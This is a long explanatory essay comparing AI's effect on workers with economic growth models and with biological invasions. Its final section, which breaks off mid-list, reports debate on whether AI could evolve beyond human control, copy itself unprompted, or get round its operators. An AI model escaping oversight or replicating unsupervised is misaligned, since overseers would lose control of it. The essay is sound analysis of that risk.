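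Cheap AI makes other things cheaper too. If a cook's wage falls from $10 an hour to ten cents, an hour's pay still buys the cooking of one meal or the writing of five reports. The danger comes from things that AI does not make cheaper. If ingredients, rent and heating still cost $20 a day, the cook has to work 200 hours a day to pay for them instead of two.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) makes a strong case for something like the higher price. AI needs computing power, or compute, and people do not. Smith imagines a unit of compute that could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 in that hour. It still makes sense to leave the doctor's work to the human, because using the AI for it would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medicine.

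Many technologists reply that compute will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for AI, so its opportunity cost would rise without limit. This shows that the price of AI will stay above zero, but not that it will stay high. If an AI hour sells for $200 and costs $2 to supply, firms will build data centres until the price comes down, unless something stops them. Smith suggests that the cost of a chip factory, which doubles about every four years, might do so, as might government restrictions on the land and energy that data centres use. Smith presents well-paid human work as a possibility that depends on such limits, and says that many readers mistook it for a prediction.

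### Growth models

In some economic models, wages, investment and automation affect one another. One such model, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), divides all work into small tasks of differing complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. When it passes the most complex task people can do, the economy has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything people can. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another.

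Automation at first raises wages in this model. Machines take over some tasks, and people concentrate on the remaining ones, which limit total output. Later, people crowd into so few tasks that their work is no longer scarce. This happens when the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where L is the supply of labour and K is the supply of capital, measured so that one unit does as much as one worker on an automated task. From then on, a worker earns the same as a unit of capital.

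In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there is ten times as much capital as labour, which puts the tipping point at 10/11, or 91%, of tasks. Wages rise faster and faster until machines do about 80% of tasks, then begin to fall at around 83% and lose about 85% of their value. Extrapolating from the first three-quarters of automation would not predict this fall.

More capital delays the tipping point, so wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios for this.

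| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grow roughly in step with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

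"Collapse" here means a fall to the earnings of a unit of capital, not to zero. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, the wage drops from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, a loss of nearly two-thirds. These simulations leave out technological progress other than automation. When Korinek and Suh let AI speed up research as well, wages grow faster and faster even after a collapse. When they instead add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually collapse even under business as usual. They did not model both effects together, so their work does not show which effect would be stronger.

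Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, focuses on the long run and assumes that a finite amount of compute can replicate any kind of human work and that the supply of compute grows without bound. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which the economy can keep at a fixed level while everything else expands. Energy production and logistics are likely bottlenecks, while literature and hospitality may be supplementary.

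AI eventually takes on every kind of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it too. This happens despite Ricardo's rule that each side should specialise. If people did all the cooking and AI wrote all the reports, the supply of reports would grow with the supply of compute while the supply of meals stayed fixed. AI therefore has to cook as well if meals are a bottleneck. A large producer that makes both goods sets their relative price, in this example five reports per meal. People then get five reports for each meal instead of one, which is the best rate Ricardo's argument allows, but that rate does not rise however rich everyone else becomes.

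Wages therefore settle at or below the cost of the compute that could do the same work. Unlike Smith, Restrepo has the price of compute level off rather than rise for ever. If AI also does scientific research, wages in Restrepo's model can keep growing as technology improves, but total output grows faster still. With or without AI research, labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo cites an estimate that the world's computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴ operations per second, against at most about 10¹⁸ for a human brain, so ten billion brains would supply at most about one part in 10²⁶ of the total.

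Wages need not fall as their share of income shrinks. Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Any group of workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so a competitive economy must pay workers as a whole at least that much. The proof fails if the zone would have to compete with AI for land or energy.

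In a *Discussion* of the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would benefit. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, and moving from here to full automation could lower wages. Past automation lowered pay when it took over the most expert part of a job. Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes, because chips have been improving more slowly. They cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do, in which human labour stayed cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

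Two models from 2026 cover shorter periods. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from an institute of the AI company Anthropic, traces three scenarios for the United States up to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI. Wages are 11.5% lower than without AI in cognitive occupations, such as management and office work, and 34% higher in all other occupations. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. If that share would otherwise have stayed at 60%, workers as a whole earn 1.32 × 45/60 = 0.99 times what they would have earned without AI, so the owners of capital receive all of the extra output.

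Korinek and colleagues expect workers to do better once investment catches up. If firms can always build more machines at an unchanged rate of return, competition among investors means the gains go to whatever remains scarce, which in this model is labour. Restrepo reaches a different conclusion because AI can do everything in Restrepo's model, so labour is never what remains scarce. Korinek and colleagues leave out advances in robotics, which is largely why their analysis stops at 2030. How long the better outcome lasts depends on how long physical work needs people.

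Labour's share of income can fall while wages rise, so a falling share is poor evidence of falling wages. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models both using the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily AI replaces labour. More AI capital lowers labour's share if σ is above 1, but it lowers wages only if σ is above 1/α, where α is the model's exponent on other capital. That threshold is about 3 when α is 0.33. At the model's baseline of σ = 2, 10% more AI capital reduces labour's share by about 1% of its size but raises wages by about 0.35%, if other capital and the amount of labour stay the same.

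### Work that people want people to do

The ceiling on the cook's wage depends on customers not caring who cooks, but sometimes they do care. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since a contest between machines lacks the human struggle that spectators pay to watch. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, which a society may reserve for people after machines can do them. In their model, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing if there are enough of these jobs.

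Work that has to come from people could support more of them than it might seem. If households spend only 5% of their income on such work and the economy grows twelvefold, that spending would equal 60% of today's economy, which is what all workers earn now. But nothing ensures that spending will stay at 5%, or that the money will reach many people. Sport, for example, pays a few stars very well and most players nothing. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that no economic law guarantees as many such jobs as there are people who want them, or pay above any given level.

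The preference for human workers may also weaken. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from far better medical care because it lacked a human touch. Korinek and Suh add that human judges might become hard to defend if AI judges were demonstrably fairer, and that customers might eventually be unable to tell a robot priest from a human one.

Reserving work for people sacrifices more output as AI improves. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation from year 14 of their 20-year scenario to maximise wage growth. Wages then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually forgoes almost all the output it could have had. The model leaves out a reason to accept this loss in the case of judges and lawmakers, whose jobs carry influence over decisions as well as a wage.

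### Competition for land and energy

People and AI both need energy and space, and here Ricardo's premises are weakest. Matthew Barnett, who raised the objection about aristocrats, sets out the problem with a simple equation. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, writes total output as

Y = A LᵃKᵇWᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

where A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital and W is land, which nobody can add to. If AI can do all human work, more AI means more L.

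In a competitive market the wage is aY/L and the rent on a unit of land is cY/W. Suppose land's share of output, c, is 0.1, and labour (L) and capital (K) both grow a thousandfold while land and technology stay the same. The wage is then multiplied by 1,000⁻⁰·¹, so it falls by about half. Doubling the technology level, A, would restore it, and AI might well improve technology by more than that.

Measured in land, however, the wage does far worse. Dividing one formula by the other gives

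wage/rent = (a/c) × (W/L)

An hour's work now rents a thousandth as much land as before. The general level of technology, A, cancels out of this calculation, so raising it does not help. People need technology that lets them grow food and live on less land. A model can therefore show wages rising, measured in goods overall, while workers become unable to afford the land needed to grow a meal.

Hunger once put a floor under wages, because when pay fell below subsistence, workers died, labour became scarcer and pay recovered. Barnett argues that AI removes this floor, because adding more AI is profitable as long as an extra hour of its work earns more than it costs to run. Tilman's rule works the same way, with the minimum resource level in place of the running cost. Barnett expects AI's minimum to end up below the human one, since an AI that never tires would produce more from the same energy.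 In January 2025 he guessed a one-in-three chance that wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100.

Gains from trade do not prevent this. Suppose a person can earn $30 a day, and an AI company would pay $40 a day for the land and energy that keep the person alive. Every trade between the two could benefit both, but a landlord would still earn more by evicting the person. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* gives the example of the European colonisation of America, where Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to the colonists than Native Americans' land. Working horses were displaced in a similar way.

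Smith accepts this argument, and his 2026 introduction to the essay describes AI's use of land and energy as the real economic danger. He expects most governments to intervene before people starve. But he also mentions a famine in India in the late 1800s that killed millions and that cash crops are thought to have made worse. The government could have intervened, but the starving people had little influence over it. Restrepo is more hopeful about supply, since AI could also help expand the amount of usable land and energy.

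Ugo Bardi's speculative essay *The Limits to AIs* suggests that geography might keep AI and people apart. It applies Gause's principle to competition for land between farms and solar panels that power AI. Grass survives above the treeline because trees do badly there, and Bardi estimates that 30 to 40% of the Earth's ice-free land is similarly poor for solar power but decent for people. AI might also move into space, where sunlight is stronger and constant. The argument has a gap, which Bardi partly acknowledges. Trees cannot grow above the treeline, but solar panels still produce some power on poor land, so somebody could install them there too. Cheaper energy elsewhere would therefore protect people only if AI's demand stopped growing before the poorer sites became worth using.

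### Income from owning capital

Barnett does not conclude that people would starve, because they could live on dividends, public support or charity. The landlord in the example above collects $40 a day, which would go to the tenant if the tenant owned the land. Restrepo shows that even if land is scarce, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources rises with AGI. As with Davidson's argument about capital, this increase does not help people who own nothing.

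Restrepo mentions two remedies, a universal income and treating compute as a public resource whose returns go to everyone. But Thompson and colleagues warn that shareholders of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power, and then workers might not even receive the market wage that Restrepo assumes. Smith adds that the profits of AI go to people only while people own it.

### Borrowing between markets and ecosystems

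Economists and ecologists have long exchanged models. In 1967 the economist Richard Goodwin used the Lotka-Volterra predator-prey equations to explain wage growth. Lean (2025), in *Open border ecosystems*, accepts such descriptive models but objects when people borrow judgments about what ought to happen.

Lean argues against what he calls ecological globalisation, the view that species should move between regions as freely as goods do between countries. On this view, newcomers create new combinations of species, some of which will be more productive and so give people more of what they want from nature. If a native species dies out, it was inefficient, and protecting it would be like subsidising a failing firm. Lean finds parts of this view in popular books such as Fred Pearce's *The New Wild*, although not every writer he cites would accept all of it.

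Lean grants that introduced species can be useful, as when zebra mussels filter pollution out of waterways. But he argues that the comparison with trade fails in several ways. When a firm closes, another can soon serve its customers, whereas an extinct species does not come back. The number of species takes about 10 million years to recover after a mass extinction, while human cultures can diversify again within a generation. Introductions often raise the number of species in one place but make different places more alike, because the same few adaptable species spread everywhere. People in a market can also foresee trouble and change the rules, which species cannot do.

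Market reasoning about temporary losses applies much better to jobs than to human survival, because a lost trade can revive but human extinction would be as permanent as that of any other species.

Lean's main objection applies to AI too. If data centres outbid farms for land, that shows only that their owners can pay more. A person with no wage and no property cannot bid for food, however much they need it, so the market price of land would not reflect the loss of their life.

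## Biological invasions and how often they cause extinctions

In Gause's test tubes and Park's jars of flour, one species almost always died out. People have run a much larger and less controlled experiment outdoors by moving species to new regions. An invasive species is one that people bring to a new region, where it establishes itself, spreads and does harm. Invasive species have helped to cause more than half of recorded extinctions, mostly by eating or infecting native species, but competition alone has rarely eliminated a species.

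### The stages of an invasion

Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023), in *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, divide an invasion into four stages. They wrote for IPBES, an intergovernmental body that advises states on biodiversity. An "alien" species here is simply one that people brought to the region. Something can stop it at every stage:

1. Transport: people carry the species beyond its natural range, and it has to survive the journey, perhaps in a ship's ballast water.
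2. Introduction: people release it, or it escapes. Many garden plants never get past the fence.
3. Establishment: its population has to sustain itself without new arrivals. A handful of founders can die out by chance even in a good climate, and in some species they also breed poorly because there are so few of them (an Allee effect).
4. Spread: it has to move beyond the place where it first settled. It counts as invasive only if it also does harm.

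More than 37,000 alien species have established themselves somewhere in the world, and researchers have documented harm by more than 3,500 of them, or just under one in ten. The share is 6% for plants and 22% for invertebrates. These figures exclude species that arrived but failed to establish themselves, so a newly arrived species has much less than a one-in-ten chance of becoming invasive. However, many established species may do harm that nobody has studied.

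Gurevitch and Padilla (2004), in *Are invasive species a major cause of extinctions?*, suggest that a few invaders, including some rats, feral pigs, a few snakes and a few diseases, may account for most of the extinction risk from alien species. Similarly, a high failure rate among companies' AI projects would not be reassuring if the few successes could spread to every company. The comparison with AI is weakest at the third stage, because AI systems persist only while somebody pays for their chips and electricity.

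A species that fails to establish the first time may still succeed later, because people often introduce it again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% for 20 attempts and 92% for 50. According to Roy and colleagues, some of the most troublesome invaders arrived repeatedly and by several routes. Companies also try AI again with each new model, and if the models improve, each attempt is more likely to succeed than the last.

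*Scientists' warning*, a review of threats to island wildlife, explains that many species arriving on an island meet few or no parasites, predators or herbivores there. By Tilman's rule, a species with fewer losses to replace can live on less of the limiting resource, so a newcomer may outcompete a native that gathers that resource equally well. AI has a partly similar advantage, because payroll taxes, limits on working hours and rules on dismissal make people more expensive to employ but don't apply to software. Part of AI's advantage may therefore come from these taxes and rules rather than from its ability.

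An invader can also stay rare for a long time before it spreads. *Curbing the major and growing threats from invasive alien species is urgent* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2024) reports that decades can pass before anyone records the effects of alien trees or marine species. Exponential growth explains some of this delay. A population of ten that doubles every four years takes about 40 years to reach 10,000, so it can look harmless for decades while growing at a constant rate.

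In other cases, an invader spreads only after something removes an obstacle. On Christmas Island, invasive yellow crazy ants reduced the native red crabs, and the giant African land snail, another invader, then multiplied. Because of such delays, the species spreading today depend partly on trade from decades ago, and ecologists call the invasions still to come an "invasion debt". Similarly, a profession that is slow to adopt AI could still change rapidly later, for instance after a legislature drops a rule that requires a human signature.

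### Invaders that people wanted

People introduced many of the worst invaders on purpose. *Scientists' warning* lists goats, sheep, pigs, pet cats, garden plants, and foxes and deer for hunting. It also lists animals brought in to control pests, such as cane toads and mongooses. When the giant African land snail became a pest on Pacific islands, people introduced the rosy wolfsnail to eat it. The wolfsnail ate native snails instead, and biologists think it wiped out at least 134 species.

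Nobody involved in these introductions intended an extinction. Roy and colleagues observe that the benefits of an introduction often go to a few people or industries, while many others suffer the harm, often for a long time. They estimate that invasions cost more than $423 billion worldwide in 2019, of which 8% was spending on control and the rest was damage. The cost has quadrupled every decade since 1970.

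Kulveit and colleagues fear the same pattern with AI. The pattern also undermines the argument that AI cannot hurt people on balance because people choose to adopt it. But people can withdraw software more easily than they can remove an introduced snail, as long as they have not come to depend on the software.

### One cause among several

Invasive species contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions of animals and plants, according to Roy and colleagues, and were the only driver in 16%. They therefore acted alone in roughly a quarter of the extinctions they contributed to, while the rest also involved other causes, such as people hunting the species or farming its habitat. Of the extinctions in which invaders were a major cause, 90% happened on islands.

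Estimates of how many extinctions invasive species have caused vary because so little is known about most extinctions. Gurevitch and Padilla reported that fewer than 2% of 762 extinctions had alien species listed as a cause, but this is hard to reconcile with other counts. Bird specialists, for instance, attributed 65 of 129 bird extinctions mainly to invaders. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* gives later figures of 261 of 782 extinct animals and 39 of 153 extinct plants, or 32% overall. These come from the Red List, the international register of threatened species, which has no cause listed for nearly half of these extinctions. Leaving those out raises the share to 63%, close to the IPBES figure.

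To estimate the chance that an invasion will cause an extinction, we need the share of invaders that have caused one, which none of these percentages measures. Roy and colleagues count at least 218 invasive species that have eliminated a native species from some area, causing 1,215 local extinctions in total. Those 218 species are about 6% of known invaders and 0.6% of established alien species. Both percentages are minimums, but they are far below 60%. Anyone who used the 60% figure as a rough risk for people facing AI would be confusing the share of extinctions that involved invaders with the share of invaders that cause extinctions.

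### Predators, diseases and competitors

Competition is one of the most common ways invaders harm native species. It accounts for 24% of the harms in the IPBES assessment, behind changes to the ecosystem, such as its soil or water (27%), and ahead of predation (18%) and the eating of plants (12%). *A scoping literature review on the impacts of non-native species* (Seeburrun, Baider and colleagues, 2026) found that competition and predation were the most studied harms on Mauritius. About a third of the 273 effects in the review were beneficial, mostly because the non-native species provided food.

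An invader can harm a plant by slowing its growth without bringing it close to extinction. Predators such as foxes, cats and rats caused four-fifths of the vertebrate extinctions linked to introduced species, according to an analysis by the ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines reported in The New York Times (2008). On Guam, the brown tree snake eliminated ten native bird species, including a flycatcher that lived nowhere else. In the Galápagos, black rats are the only documented cause of the extinction of two species of rice rat.

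*Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals* (McCreless, Huff and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,656 island populations of threatened or extinct vertebrates, of which 651 had disappeared since 1500. It sorted the introduced mammals into 12 groups. Rats, cats, pigs, and a combined group of mongooses and the weasel family accounted for most of the variation in losses. Goats and rabbits, which eat plants, mattered less globally. Rats did more damage to some kinds of native animal on small islands, possibly because large islands have more places to hide. These are correlations, and rats and pigs also compete with native animals or damage their habitat, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of predation from these other effects.

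Introduced diseases can be just as deadly. Gurevitch and Padilla's data include 68 imperiled American birds threatened by alien species. Disease affected about a third of them, and all the affected birds were in Hawaii. Chytrid fungus, which infects the skin of amphibians, has probably wiped out dozens of frog species, many of them on continents.

There is much less evidence that competition from introduced species causes extinctions. Davis (2003), in *Biotic Globalization*, concluded that such competition is unlikely to be a common cause of extinction, compared with predation and habitat loss. Gurevitch and Padilla looked at 602 imperiled American plants that experts considered threatened by alien species. Only 4% of them faced alien plants without also facing livestock, alien herbivores or direct destruction of their habitat. They argue that if competition from alien plants were a main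 cause of decline, it should be the only threat to more species.

Sax and Gaines also studied plants on six islands and island groups. Introduced plants kept establishing themselves at a steady pace, with no sign that the islands were full. New Zealand now has roughly 2,000 native plant species and roughly 2,000 introduced ones growing wild, yet botanists know of only three native plants that have died out.

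However, the number of species can stay the same or rise even as alien species replace native ones. *Strong indication of an extinction‐based saturation of the flora* (Greimler, Schulze and colleagues, 2018) compares plots surveyed in 1917 and 2011 on the Chilean island of Alejandro Selkirk. The plots held 103 species in 1917 and 101 in 2011, but alien plants had become more common and plants unique to the islands rarer. Some ecologists reply to Sax and Gaines that many plant extinctions are merely delayed.

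Sax explained the difference to The New York Times: "If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives." A competitor, by contrast, has to be better at using a shared resource, and few species are better in every soil and season. A predator with other food can also stay numerous while its prey becomes rare. Suppose a bird population can grow at a rate of at most 0.5 per year, and each cat kills 1% of the birds per year. If rabbits keep more than 50 cats alive, the cats will eliminate the birds, however much food the birds have. A competitor that uses only some of the resources a native species needs may leave it enough to stop the decline.

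### Drivers and passengers

When invaders spread as natives decline, something else may be causing both. For example, loggers who clear a forest kill native plants and make room for alien ones. Ecologists call an invader a driver if it displaces the natives itself, and a passenger if another change harms the natives and favours the invader. Removing a passenger does little to help the natives.

The effects of an invader and of habitat damage are often hard to tell apart, even when the invader is a notorious predator. The Nile perch, which people introduced to Lake Victoria in the mid-twentieth century, is often blamed for the loss of native cichlid fish. Gurevitch and Padilla point out that the cichlids probably began to decline in the 1920s, when railways and erosion were damaging the shore. Later pollution reduced underwater visibility from 8 metres to 1.5, which removing the perch would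 not fix.

California's grasslands offer a cleaner test because fences can keep out cattle, one of the suspected causes. Annual grasses from the Mediterranean have largely replaced the native plants there over two centuries, the same period in which European settlers brought cattle. In *California annual grass invaders*, HilleRisLambers, Yelenik and colleagues (2010) asked whether the grasses took over because they were better competitors or because they coped better with cattle.

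The researchers fenced cattle out of half of each of five blocks of pasture in Santa Barbara County. In every half they sowed a different species in each of 11 small plots, five native and six Mediterranean, and sowed a twelfth plot with all 11. In the ungrazed single-species plots they measured how much nitrogen, phosphorus, water and light the plants left unused. These amounts are an estimate of R*, the minimum resource level in Tilman's rule, so the better competitor should leave less.

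The invaders did not reduce any of the four resources to a lower level than the natives did. The mixed plots confirmed that the natives could compete successfully with the invaders until cattle arrived.

| Natives' share of the mixed plots | Without cattle | With cattle |
|---|---|---|
| Plant mass | 59% | 24.5% |
| Seed mass | 54.8% | 9.7% |

Without cattle, the species that left the least nitrogen and light in their own plots made up most of the mixture, as Tilman's rule predicts. This relationship disappeared when cattle grazed the plots. The species that suffered least from grazing when grown alone did not dominate the grazed mixtures either, so the cattle seem to have changed how the plants competed. HilleRisLambers and colleagues suggest an evolutionary reason. The Mediterranean grasses had lived with dense herds of livestock for more than 6,000 years, while the Californian plants had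 been exposed to few large grazers since many of the continent's big mammals died out over 10,000 years ago.

The experiment covered one growing season at one heavily grazed site, and a comparison of 11 species could miss a modest difference in competitive ability. Even so, the invaders look much more like passengers than drivers of the change. The change may still be hard to undo. Elsewhere in California, invasive grasses have often stayed dominant for decades after grazing stopped, perhaps because too few native seeds remain.

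People could lose work in the same way. If tax law favours machines over wages, restricting one AI product may achieve little, because employers would still have a reason to automate. Changing the tax law might do more. The grassland also shows that equal ability does not protect anyone when conditions favour the competitor. A call-centre worker who handles complaints as well as an AI system could still lose the job because the company decides to answer calls around the clock.

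### Red and grey squirrels

The replacement of the red squirrel by the grey in Britain and Ireland is one of the best-documented cases of one mammal replacing a similar one. In 1876 a landowner, Thomas Brocklehurst, released a pair of North American grey squirrels at Henbury Park in Cheshire. Other landowners liked the look of them, and about 30 more releases followed over the next half-century. Ireland's grey squirrels descend from about a dozen that arrived at Castle Forbes, in County Longford, in 1911. The British government banned the import and keeping of grey squirrels in 1937, but by then they were spreading on their own. A 2018 estimate put Britain's population at 2.7 million greys and 287,000 reds, with most of the reds in Scotland.

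Red and grey squirrels compete for the same seeds and nuts. Greys are nearly twice as heavy, live at higher densities in broadleaved woods and digest acorns better. They also steal nuts that reds have buried. *Alien species and interspecific competition* (Gurnell, Wauters and colleagues, 2004) compared woods with and without greys and found that greys harmed reds mainly by reducing recruitment. Where greys were dense, fewer young reds joined the population, but adult reds stayed about as long as elsewhere, so watching only the adults would have revealed little of the harm. Reds hold out best in large conifer forests, where the small seeds suit reds better than greys.

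Greys also carry squirrelpox, a virus that seldom makes them ill but usually kills a red squirrel within a couple of weeks. *Ecological replacement of native red squirrels by invasive greys driven by disease* (Tompkins, White and Boots, 2003) modelled the replacement in Norfolk. With competition alone, the reds in the model disappeared much more slowly than the real ones had. Adding the virus brought the model close to the actual decline, even though few reds were infected at any one time. *Disease threats posed by alien species* (Rushton, Lurz and colleagues, 2006) found that reds declined 17 to 25 times faster in regions where greys carried the virus than where they did not.

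Competition from grey squirrels can drive reds to local extinction even without the virus. In northern Italy, where researchers have not found squirrelpox, greys released near Turin in 1948 have replaced reds over a wide area. In Britain, disease left people far less time to respond.

A returning predator then reversed the replacement in some places. The pine marten, a cat-sized relative of the weasel, had disappeared from most of Britain and much of Ireland after centuries of trapping and forest clearance, but it began to recover once it had legal protection. Sheehy and Lawton (2014), in *Population crash in an invasive species following the recovery of a native predator*, reported that greys had vanished from about 9,000 square kilometres of the Irish midlands as martens increased. Reds had become common there again after an absence of up to 30 years.

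Martens eat both red and grey squirrels. Sheehy, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *The enemy of my enemy is my friend*, surveyed woods in Scotland and found that greys were scarcer and reds more widespread where the returning martens were more active. Reds may recognise the danger better, since in a later experiment in Northern Ireland they avoided feeders that smelled of marten and greys did not. So the greys' advantage had depended partly on people having removed the martens. Greys may survive in towns, which martens tend to avoid.

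On Anglesey, an island of about 700 square kilometres off the Welsh coast, people removed the grey squirrels. By 1998 only about 40 red squirrels were left, in a single wood. Trappers killed more than 6,000 greys over the next 15 years, and the squirrelpox virus became rarer as their numbers fell. By 2015 the island had no established greys and about 700 reds. Volunteers still have to watch for new greys, because two bridges connect Anglesey to the mainland, where greys remain common.

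The red squirrel lives across Europe and northern Asia, so the species was never close to extinction, but it disappeared from nearly all of lowland England.

### A threat model that rests on competition

These invasions give little support to a forecast that competition with AI will end in human extinction. A forecaster would have to add a second source of harm to make it more plausible, such as a war, an engineered disease or the loss of conditions that people need. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario of neglected supply chains already includes such a harm, and it resembles ecosystem change, the most common way invaders harm native species.

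The rarity of extinction is much less comforting for income and influence, which people can lose without dying. A translator who can no longer find work in her country is not helped by translators still having work elsewhere. These losses are more like the disappearance of red squirrels from lowland England, which competition alone could have caused, though more slowly.

The record may also understate what a strong competitor can do, since most introduced plants are not strong competitors. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* proposes when competition could eliminate native species. The danger is greatest when the invader is highly competitive but very similar to the native, when people plant it intensively and when it has escaped its natural enemies. The theory predicts local and delayed extinctions, after gradual changes in how common each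 species is. AI could fit this description better than most plants, because companies design it to do the same work as people and spend heavily on spreading it.

The comparison with island species is worrying because humanity, like them, has nowhere else to go if it loses its home. But people number more than eight billion and live in almost every climate, whereas many of the extinct island species had small populations and no experience of predators. The frequency of past extinctions is a weak guide in any case, since AI, unlike invasive rats or grasses, has thousands of engineers improving it every year.

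The red squirrels on Anglesey recovered because people, who were not competing with either red or grey squirrels, helped them. People losing to AI would have to help themselves, and could do so only while they still had enough influence over governments and companies.

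## Whether AI resembles a feral, a domesticated or a mutually dependent population

People decide how a domesticated population reproduces, whereas a feral population reproduces without human choice. Grey squirrels, for example, spread across Britain on their own after landowners released a few. AI systems mostly spread because people order more copies, but researchers disagree about whether AI will resemble a feral or a domesticated population. A third possibility is mutualism, in which two populations benefit each other.

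Biologists use these words less strictly. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, point out that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others, and that many domestic species did not arise simply through human control. The narrow definition is useful for AI because it isolates the question of who decides how many copies there will be.

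### The case for evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue that AI may soon undergo Darwinian evolution. This requires entities that produce copies and pass on differences that affect how many copies each entity leaves, but it doesn't require DNA. Developers already create variants of prompts and whole models and select among them, and some let AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) rewrite their own code.

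In Müller and colleagues' "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In their "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes, so whatever copies itself best becomes common.

Tierra, a program by the ecologist Tom Ray, shows what can happen in the second setting. According to *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, small programs competed for memory and processor time inside one computer, with results Ray had not planned. Shorter programs that copied themselves faster took over. Then parasites appeared, which needed other programs to reproduce, followed by parasites of the parasites and eventually cooperation.

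Such evolution could be dangerous long before AI matches human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without having any intelligence. It warns that imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. It also claims that an efficient self-copying system will sooner or later divert resources people need to survive. That claim is too strong, because introduced species also multiply and use resources that natives need, yet few have eliminated a native species.

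### Boudry's objection

The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that AI evolves, but thinks it evolves as dogs and maize did. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he examines the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues consider a step towards the ecosystem scenario. The system selects an AI agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite the agent, and tests the result on programming tasks. Boudry counts this as breeding because people chose the tests, and an agent that fails them leaves few or no descendants.

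Müller and colleagues reply that thousands of users copy and modify openly available models for their own ends, which looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that farming was always like that, since countless medieval farmers bred crops and dogs without any central plan, and their differing tastes pulled the breeds in different directions. Some people will breed AI to be addictive or to attack computers, but Boudry compares this to cigarettes, whose harm comes from the intentions of tobacco companies and not from blind evolution.

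Müller and colleagues argue that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk and fur, which didn't affect whether people could control them, while developers breed AI for intelligence, the ability that lets people control other species. Boudry disagrees, pointing to chess programs, which became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI agent with access to a company's computers has many more ways to get round its operator.

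Boudry's reassurance is conditional, since he and Friederich agree in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that superintelligent AI could be a grave danger if it reproduced without supervision. Boudry thinks some AI probably will go feral one day, by accident or through malice, and expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. However, introduced diseases and predators have wiped out many species that had never encountered them before. Boudry mentions that people exterminated several large mammals, but he expects tame AI to help defend people against feral AI.

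A feral population would also start from domesticated ancestors. A commenter under Boudry's essay notes that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. Domestication often makes animals and plants worse at living in the wild, but the review *Getting Back to Nature* reports that many have gone feral anyway.

### Measuring evolvability

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can also go wrong. Developers have to judge a complex AI system by its behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss a rare but catastrophic failure. If a failure happens once in 100,000 uses, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has a 90% chance of never seeing it. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. They accept that this ability did not come from evolution, but say it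 could make the ecosystem scenario possible.

They then appeal to the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. This goes further than the principle, which covers only cost-effective measures. Still, the practical disagreement is small, because Boudry also wants a ban on AI agents that replicate in the wild. The two sides differ mainly about how close that danger is.

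Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want to settle such questions by measurement. They would examine the whole system in which a model operates for five properties:

1. **Replication:** it can create new instances by itself.
2. **Heredity:** its prompts, memories, tools, code or policies persist.
3. **Variation:** it can change these, for instance by rewriting or merging them.
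4. **Selection:** rewards, test scores, sales, survival or evasion affect which variants last.
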